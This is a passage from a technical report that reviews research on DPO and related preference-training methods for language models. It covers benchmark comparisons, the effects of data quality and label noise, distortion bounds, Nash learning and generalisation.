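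This changes the goal of training as well as the method. SimPO's best policy doesn't depend on a reference model, whereas in the earlier example with a β of 5, the reference model outweighed people's preferences even in the best policy. Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy close to its starting point, but the researchers measured a low KL divergence in practice. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the ability of language models to learn new material without forgetting the old.

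*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* compares SimPO with eight other methods and stresses that all of them, including DPO, need careful tuning. The table shows some of the results for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. The base model had received only SFT on public data, while the instruct model was a finished chat model. AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for response length.

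| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 16.2% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 5.6% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

IPO, KTO and ORPO all trail DPO on AlpacaEval 2, although KTO and ORPO had beaten it in their own designers' tests. SimPO likewise wins the comparison that its designers ran, and some evidence from elsewhere supports its lead. Xiao, Chen and colleagues measured a large lead for SimPO over DPO on a Mistral model before they applied POET. Meng and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where real users vote. But SimPO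 had no lead on MT-Bench, where it and DPO both scored 7.3 out of 10 with the base model and 7.6 with the instruct model.

### Is PPO better when it is well tuned?

DPO's early success came partly from comparisons with PPO, such as the one on Reddit summaries in which people preferred DPO's output. PPO has many more settings to get right, so a weak PPO result may reflect poor tuning. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, examined why PPO did so poorly on academic benchmarks and found three techniques that mattered:

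- normalising the advantages, so that they have a consistent scale
- training on large batches
- slowly updating the reference model as a moving average instead of freezing it.

Large batches helped most on code generation. With these techniques, PPO outperformed the other methods in every case that Xu and colleagues tested and achieved the best results to date on difficult programming competitions. PPO also outperformed DPO across varied datasets in other tests from that year, although the data and the rest of the training process also affected the results.

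These tests show that early comparisons underestimated PPO, but not that PPO's advantage comes from its loss. PPO trains on fresh samples, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset, and online DPO closed much or all of the gap with reinforcement learning in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. The models in the 2024 tests are also several generations old.

Later benchmarks compared more methods. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* covers 16 algorithms, with extensive searches over their settings, and builds on an earlier argument that PPO is poorly suited to RLHF. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms in about 3,500 training runs. All the runs used models of one size, so the results don't show whether the ranking changes as models grow.

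### One task and four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the most tightly controlled comparison of DPO variants so far. It covers about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same code, optimiser and learning rate for every algorithm. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. For reinforcement learning, the study tested three forms of GRPO but not PPO. SGRPO, which applies the loss token by token, worked best of the three.

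The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. SFT went from best to worst between 3 and 7 billion. A developer who chose a method by testing it on a small model would therefore have chosen wrongly for the 7-billion-parameter model.

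SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but used about eight times as much computing time. It did slightly worse than DPO at 0.5 billion, perhaps because the smallest model found too few correct solutions to learn from. The differences between forms of GRPO were even larger. A second form scored 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and a third collapsed to 5.2%.

The gaps between methods were much smaller on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of the five methods Li compared spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. With that many problems and an accuracy of about 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the MATH results don't show which method is better. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' averages were within 0.47 points of each other and within 0.3 points of the untrained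 model's.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model trains on. A simpler explanation for the general test results is that brief training on school arithmetic hardly changed the models' behaviour elsewhere. If so, the scores can't show which method would do best when developers train for the abilities those tests measure. The MATH result is harder to interpret because the study gives no score for the untrained model.

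### Why did SimPO move from last to first?

The explanation that Li favours is scale, but much of the reversal depends on how the test extracts an answer. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible extraction looks for a number in the response more generally. The main results use strict matching. The two rules give different rankings for the 7-billion-parameter models:

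| Method | Strict matching | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With flexible extraction, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth out of five. Li interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign that it learned formatting especially well. The gap could also mean that SimPO's responses more often continue past the answer and mention other numbers, which would make flexible extraction pick the wrong one.

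Formatting had an even larger effect at 3 billion parameters. Before training, the model scored 62.9% with flexible extraction but only 10.7% with strict matching, so it solved most problems but rarely gave the answer in the required format. In the original runs, DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%. SFT and SimPO also reduced the flexible score by about 20 points. All three methods seem to have made the model worse at finding the answer or at stating it clearly, although SFT and DPO look like improvements in a table of strict scores.

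At 1.5 billion parameters the two rules agree closely, so formatting can't explain why SimPO came last there, but its settings might. Li describes the variants' settings as the published defaults, but used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. With these values, the chosen response's typical token probability must be about 148 times the rejected one's to reach the required margin. With the settings Meng and colleagues recommend, a ratio between 1.2 and 2.1 is enough.

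Because the target is so distant, the weight on a pair barely falls as the model learns it. The weight starts at 0.62 and is still 0.61 when the chosen response's typical token probability is twice the rejected one's. If β were 2, it would have fallen to 0.29. Training with an almost constant weight resembles the unlikelihood training described earlier, which led to repetitive text. These settings can't fully explain SimPO's results on small models, since SimPO improved on the starting model at 7 billion parameters with the same settings. But they make the small-model scores poor evidence about SimPO as its designers intended it.

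The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with and without LoRA. SimPO scored 6.9% both times, and the SFT and DPO scores changed by less than two points. LoRA is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but ruling it out would require full training at 7 billion parameters, which was beyond the available hardware.

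A programming error further weakens the 7-billion-parameter result. Researchers repeat runs with different random seeds to measure how much results vary by chance, but here the seed was never passed to the code that orders the training data, so repeated runs were almost always identical. Li found and corrected the error, then repeated the runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, where there is in effect one run per method. After the correction, three SimPO runs at 1.5 billion ranged from 36.9% to 41.1%, and two DPO runs at 3 billion scored 16.5% and 12.4%. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion is only two points, smaller than either of these spreads, so there is very little evidence for the recommendation to prefer SimPO for models of that size and above.

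### Could the test have found a better variant?

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8%. None of the alternatives was significantly better, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

| Method | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
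| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers often accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05, but with 19 comparisons, at least one is more likely to fall below that threshold by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by 19 and requires a p-value below 0.0026. Some correction is sensible because, if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value as low as ORPO's about a fifth of the time.

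The corrected test can miss real improvements. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. For another method that varied as much, the true difference would have to be about eight points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Li's claim that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference is therefore far too optimistic. ORPO's four-point gain may well be real, especially since ORPO includes the SFT loss on chosen responses and SFT was the best offline method at this size.

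For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, as they would if the seed had no effect on training. Yet every method's accuracy varied between runs. The study doesn't explain this discrepancy, so it isn't clear how much independent evidence the five runs provide.

The results therefore show only that no variant had a detectable advantage over DPO in this test, not that changing the loss is worth about one point. Li contrasts that one point with about 50 points for model size, but most of the 50 points existed before training, since the untrained models already ranged from 19.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 75.8% at 7 billion.

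The study also used correct answers to arithmetic problems in place of human preferences. This makes scoring easy and objective, but some of the faults that the variants address hardly arise. IPO is meant for cases where annotators disagree but a small sample hides the disagreement, whereas the correctness of an arithmetic answer doesn't depend on the annotator. KTO is most useful when feedback doesn't come in pairs, but the study's feedback did. SimPO's largest gains had come in open-ended conversation, which Li didn't test.

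Even so, the general advice to start with plain DPO is reasonable, because the variants' advantages have been inconsistent across studies and each variant adds settings that developers must tune. Lambert argues from experience that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### DPO in released models

DPO appeared in May 2023. According to Lambert, developers took until around that autumn to find data and settings that made it work well, and the first prominent results were the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Work on DPO variants peaked in 2024, and by 2025 much of the excitement had moved to reinforcement learning.

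DPO didn't disappear, but it became one stage among several. Lambert lists these models from 2025:

| Model | Release | How developers used DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | After SFT, on responses that include the model's reasoning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | After SFT, on responses that include the model's reasoning |
| Liquid AI's LFM2 | November 2025 | On semi-online data, before a final stage of reinforcement learning |
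| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | In one offline stage, combined with a loss that classifies responses |

Two of these recipes change the original loss in ways that resemble DPO's variants. LFM2 adjusts the DPO loss for length, as SimPO does. Nemotron 3 adds binary classifier optimization, which, like KTO, learns from labels on individual responses. Although its training loss doesn't include a reward model, its developers used a generative one to score the data.

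LFM2 shows how the two methods can divide the work, with DPO teaching preferences before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Lambert hypothesises that DPO helps most in recipes like Olmo 3's, where training data from many different teacher models leave the new model with uneven behaviour. DPO may add less when the earlier training stages are cleaner.

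## How do the preference data shape what DPO learns?

A preference pair records which of two responses was preferred, but not how good either was, how far apart they were in quality, whether the annotator made a mistake, or whether other people would have made the same choice. Two datasets of the same size can therefore lead DPO to very different policies.

### Learning from weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training on a pair of weak responses can improve a stronger model if one response is reliably better than the other. They argue that imitation, by contrast, can improve a model only if the responses are better than its own.

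Their simplest test used the number of bold headings in a response as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response before training. In the runs below, the training responses had only two or three.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
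| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards writing three headings. DPO trained it to prefer more headings, and it went far beyond either response in the pair, turning almost every word into a heading. A model can surpass its data in this way, but the pairs don't show where it should stop.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that the Allen Institute for AI trained further with DPO to make Tülu 3. Tülu 3's original preference data contain responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o ranked at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller model in the same family, with no judge to check which was better. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

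| Source of preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset matched the original one, but its chosen responses were weak only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on MATH, about twice Tülu-3-8B-SFT's 31.2%, so Tülu could learn some mathematics from its responses. The Llama pair gives cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 75.7%, slightly below the starting model's 76.0%, yet DPO on the Llama pairs raised the starting model's score to 81.5%.

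Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature. A student model is trained to prefer one teacher model's labels to those of a less accurate teacher, which moves its weights towards the better teacher's and away from the worse teacher's. The difference between the teachers' weights points partly towards the correct weights, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The rest of the difference is noise from the teachers' errors, but with many features it is nearly always unrelated to the student's errors, so it does little harm if training stops early enough. Language models trained on similar text may share more errors than the teachers in this proof do.

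Training on pairs in which the preferred response is better than the rejected one doesn't always improve the policy. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap in ratings reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse than it was before DPO. The preferred and rejected responses both became less probable during that training, and both were probably much better than what the policy would have written itself.

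### Does the quality of the chosen response matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, using the same starting model. They had a reward model sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then trained on different combinations. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the UltraFeedback prompts:

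| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. Improving the chosen response also widened the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran a second comparison that kept the gap almost constant. Better chosen responses still added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses added about one point.

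Most of these measurements are compatible with Geng's. In both studies, weak pairs improved the model, and widening the gap eventually stopped helping. Even training on the low and worst responses in Pan's table doubled the starting model's win rate.

The studies do disagree about whether the chosen responses set a ceiling. Pan and colleagues derive the policy with the lowest DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π⁺ and π⁻:

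π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × [ π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) ]^(1/β)

They infer that DPO is unlikely to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. But the formula depends on a ratio, so it allows exactly that. In this example β is 1, and the chosen responses are worse on average than the reference model's:

| Quality | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Policy after DPO | Policy if the reference model writes the rejected responses |
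|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Good | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Good responses are twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, so DPO makes them more common than in any of the three sources. In the last column, the rejected responses come from the reference model. DPO then reproduces the chosen distribution, which makes the policy worse.

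Pan and colleagues observed this copying in practice. When the current policy wrote the rejected responses and the chosen ones stayed fixed, DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from SFT on the chosen responses alone. The chosen responses limit the policy in that set-up, but not in Geng's, where a weaker model wrote the rejected responses.

Geng and colleagues found little benefit from chosen responses better than the model's own, while Pan and colleagues found steady gains. The choice of benchmarks explains part of this difference. In Pan's UltraFeedback tests, moving from low to best chosen responses raised the average of the four benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2 by only 2.9 points, and AlpacaEval 2 counts for one-eleventh of Geng's average. Developers who can get excellent chosen responses should probably use them, especially for open-ended conversation, but a reliable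 quality gap between chosen and rejected responses may work nearly as well for many other tasks.

### What a flipped label does

Annotators sometimes lose concentration or misread a response, and record the opposite of what they prefer. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2, and a fifth of the labels flip at random. A then wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of the recorded comparisons, and the DPO loss is lowest at a reward difference of about 1. With unlimited data, random flips shrink the difference but don't reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels.

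Flipped labels can do more damage in a real dataset, where most pairs have a single label. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy seems to rank incorrectly, and a flipped pair looks like one. If the policy rightly favours a response by two points, one flipped label outweighs seven correct ones.

Robust losses change these weights. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares two existing ones, cDPO and rDPO, with its own, FA-DPO. Both cDPO and rDPO assume that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped and that the developer can supply ε. cDPO subtracts ε from DPO's weight, which stops the policy from becoming too confident in any label. rDPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε), which makes the average gradient over flipped and correct labels equal to the gradient from clean data.

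FA-DPO instead estimates a separate ε for each pair. It uses the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. If p is the probability, according to the policy, that people prefer the response labelled as chosen, the loss is

−log( (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) )

The table gives the weight on a pair when ε is 0.2. A negative weight pushes against the label.

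| Loss | Policy agrees with the label by 2 points | Policy is neutral | Policy disagrees by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| FA-DPO | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

FA-DPO gives little weight to a label that strongly contradicts the policy's prediction, and reverses the label if the estimated flip probability ε exceeds 0.5. This helps if the policy is right, but otherwise preserves its mistake. The proof that FA-DPO can learn the flip probabilities therefore assumes that the policy already predicts true preferences accurately.

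Xu, Ye and colleagues tested the losses on Pythia-1B with flips that depended on each pair's content. The table shows win rates against the SFT model. In HH_Golden, the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources.

| Loss | HH_Golden, no added flips | HH_Golden, 10% | HH_Golden, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 10% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
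| DPO | 87.0% | 34.1% | 26.9% | 67.0% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| cDPO | 88.4% | 57.0% | 49.1% | 66.7% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| rDPO | 77.3% | 82.8% | 54.1% | 65.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 88.7% | 88.9% | 78.6% | 66.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels caused DPO to make the model much worse instead of much better, although its implicit reward still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, flipping 40% of the labels cut DPO's ranking accuracy to 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but hardly changed its win rate. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how badly label noise has harmed a model's writing.

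FA-DPO's lead would probably be smaller on real annotation errors, because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to detect them. They did give FA-DPO only the length features, so that the match would be imperfect. FA-DPO still led on larger models. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, it beat DPO by 68.5% to 56.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and by 59.0% to 35.4% on Mistral-7B.

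### Adding ratings to pairs

If annotators also rate the responses, developers can tell whether the preferred response is slightly better or much better. Comparisons alone are a poor way to measure the difference when it is large. People choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 5 and 99.9% of the time when they differ by 7, so it takes hundreds of comparisons to tell the two cases apart.

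Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose two ways to use the rating gap, g, which is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. With m for the difference between the policy's implicit rewards, the losses on a pair are

RDPO: −log σ( m − (β/β₁) g )

ML-RDPO: −log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V)

RDPO requires a larger margin for pairs with a larger rating gap, and a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. ML-RDPO keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty when the margin differs from the rating gap. V is the assumed variance of the errors in the ratings. ML-RDPO can also learn from pairs without ratings because its two terms are separate.

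The proven benefit is in how much data the methods need. The known bounds on how far DPO's policy can fall short of the best one grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards, while ML-RDPO's bound grows only polynomially if the ratings are accurate. If the ratings are poor, suitable settings keep both new methods' guarantees about as good as DPO's.

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which includes ratings from GPT-4, and tested each on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the pairs had no rating. When the researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance barely dropped at a moderate β₁ of 0.1 but fell quickly at 0.025, which gives the ratings more weight.

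Part of RDPO's gain may come from weaker regularisation, because its objective adds the rating to the reward that the preferences already imply. With β and β₁ both at 0.1 and perfect ratings, its ideal policy is the one classic RLHF would reach with β at 0.05. Comparing RDPO with DPO at the same β therefore doesn't isolate the value of the ratings. ML-RDPO doesn't have this problem.

### When people want different things

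Human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks to give a reliable signal, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data. On matters of taste or values, raters can disagree even when each reports their preferences correctly.

Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, with these values on a scale from 0 to 1:

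| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If everyone always picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry reward model then gives A a reward log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than B's. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, even this small difference makes the optimal policy answer A 98% of the time. People then get an average value of 0.37, when they could have had 0.70.

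The result changes if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses A over B with probability σ(k × (value of A − value of B)). The larger k is, the more consistently people choose the option they value more.

| k | Chance that a mild supporter of A chooses A | Share of comparisons A wins | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of A in the best policy |
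|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 38% | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 73% | 44% | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| No randomness | 100% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.98 |

When k is 5, the mild supporters of A often choose B, while the supporters of B almost never choose A. The votes therefore reflect how strongly people feel, and the single reward ranks B first. Above a k of about 16, the votes carry too little information about strength, and the reward ranks A first. The values people place on the responses are the same in every row. More comparisons wouldn't correct the error, because the reward already reproduces the share of votes exactly.

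### How far RLHF and DPO can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad such errors can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could give people to the average value the method's policy gives them. A distortion of 2 means that people may get as little as half the average value that was possible. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, a policy that can take any form, and people who choose as in the example above. Under these assumptions, DPO and classic RLHF reach the same policy, so they have the same distortion. Gölz and colleagues call the decisiveness parameter β, but this report uses k because DPO's β is unrelated.

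Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

This ratio compares how much mild and strong preferences count in the votes. The logistic curve is steepest where two responses have almost equal value and flattens as the difference grows. With k at 5, a very mild preference shifts the vote about 2.5 times as much per unit of difference in value as the strongest possible one.

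The proof uses this to build a case that no method can solve. A small minority values only one special response, and everyone else places a tiny value on each of the other responses. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons. The special response is worth 2.5 times as much on average as the others when k is 5, but the data look like coin tosses, so a method can only find it by luck.

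| k | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The upper bound for RLHF and DPO is the square of the first number. Their true worst case lies between the two columns. For large k, it is at least about k, which is twice the unavoidable level.

A limit on the KL divergence from the reference model can make the problem much worse. Suppose there are three responses, D, E and F, and k is 10. Almost everyone values F at 1, D at 0.1 and E at 0, but 0.02% of people value E at 1 and the others at 0. Both D and E nearly always lose to F, but because of the few people who prefer E, it wins 0.025% of the time, while D wins 0.022%. If nearly all the comparisons involve F, the fitted reward is slightly higher for E than for D, because DPO and reward models both favour accuracy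 on common pairs.

Suppose also that the reference model almost never writes F, and that the KL limit keeps F rare but lets the policy shift freely between D and E. RLHF and DPO then choose E, with an average value of 0.0002, over D, with an average value of 0.1. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with k. If the two responses need not be drawn independently, so that the data can favour particular pairs, the distortion has no limit.

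This failure occurs only when the preference data differ greatly from the reference model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the reference model generates the pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO. The framework also assumes that different people's values can be compared on a common scale, which not everyone would accept.

### Nash learning from human feedback

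*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method that uses a preference model to estimate how often one response beats another, instead of giving each response a score. The goal of training is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy within the KL limit. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred response. The study used the Reddit summaries to test algorithms for finding this equilibrium.

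Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, whatever the reference model, the KL limit or the choice of pairs. Its policy must at least tie with the policy that gives people the highest average value, which directly limits how much worse it can be. RLHF compares responses only through how each does against the others in the data, so distortion can enter twice. With D, E and F, Nash learning correctly chooses D, because 73% of people would pick D over E in a direct comparison.

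Nash learning can't recover information that the votes don't contain. In the earlier example, if people always pick the response they prefer, A beats B 60% of the time, so Nash learning also selects A.

Nash learning can represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, a single reward fitted to equal numbers of each pair must score all three equally, so RLHF returns the reference model. Without a KL limit, Nash learning gives each response a probability of one third, a policy that no alternative beats. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a simple way to find such a policy, in which the model competes with itself, and shows that this is equivalent to an online version of IPO. It also identifies a possible source of instability, which its proposed method is designed to remove.

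A policy that treats all users alike must still compromise between people who want different things. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. In the example with A and B, giving each person their favourite raises the average value from 0.70 to 0.76. Their method, GLHF, learns one policy with the optimal distortion bound in every group, even when groups overlap.

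They tested it on ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person. For each method, they measured distortion for the group that did worst relative to its own best fixed policy. This averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so Nash learning had helped the population as a whole at the expense of some groups. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The theory guarantees nothing in that setting, but the measured distortion was still low, so real distortion may be far below the worst case. However, the study didn't test RLHF or DPO, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing text.

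### How the number of values affects generalisation

Preference data usually cover many values at once, such as honesty, caution and politeness. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) prove a bound on how often DPO's implicit reward misranks the responses to a new prompt when the data cover K distinct values, or "concepts".

Each concept has two clusters of prompts, one that agrees with it and one that doesn't. For risk aversion, one cluster might contain statements such as "I prefer to play it safe", to which the model should answer "Yes", and the other statements to which it should answer "No". The theorem makes these assumptions:

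- The hidden embeddings in each cluster are spread narrowly around a centre. They share a common component, and the directions that separate the two clusters of each concept are at right angles to one another.
- Every response is a single token, each cluster has one correct response, and no two concepts use the same pair of responses.
- Training changes only the unembeddings and stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.
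- Each cluster supplies Q training prompts, and Q is large compared with the number of entries in an embedding and with how often concepts share tokens.

With high probability, the share of new prompts from the same clusters that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly is then at most

2KQ² exp(−Q^(1/4) / 6)

If the number of prompts per concept, Q, is fixed, doubling the number of concepts, K, doubles the bound. If the total number of prompts is fixed instead, adding concepts also leaves fewer prompts for each, which raises the bound further. The training time needed to reach the guarantee also grows in proportion to K, because each concept contributes only 1/K of the average gradient.

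The formula is useful for showing whether the bound rises or falls as its inputs change, rather than for the values it gives. Even with one concept, the bound exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, until each cluster has more than five billion prompts. The formula is a simplified version of a tighter bound that Im and Li also derive.

To check the theorem's assumptions, the researchers examined the embeddings that Llama-2-7B gives to statements about different personality traits and opinions. The embeddings shared a large component. After subtracting it, the researchers found that the embeddings for different traits were nearly at right angles, as the theorem requires. They then trained the whole model with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits. With more traits, the reward margins grew more slowly on both training and test statements.

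This supports the prediction about training speed more than the one about error. Since every run had the same number of steps, the models trained on more traits might have caught up with longer training. All the traits also used the answers "Yes" and "No", which breaks the assumption that concepts have different pairs of responses. Neither the theorem nor the experiment includes people who disagree about the same statement. Every prompt has one correct answer, so K measures how many separate things the model must learn, not how much annotators disagree.

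## Does preference training carry over to new domains?

Preference training on one kind of prompt often improves a model's responses to other kinds. How much it helps depends on the method, the starting model and how different the domains are. The training also tends to make responses less varied. Im and Li's guarantee covers only new prompts from clusters already in the training data, so the evidence on new domains comes from experiments.

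### RLHF compared with imitation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared SFT, classic RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, all based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but they didn't test DPO.

One group of models was trained to summarise Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. Another group was trained to follow instructions and then tested on two new sets of instructions. One set, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from several public sources. The other is harder and contains requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference response.

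RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every test set, familiar or new. But when the test data changed from Reddit to news, or from familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, every method's win rate fell by a similar amount. Only on the multi-step instructions did RLHF's win rate fall much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows with the distance between training and test prompts, although the evidence comes mainly from one dataset.

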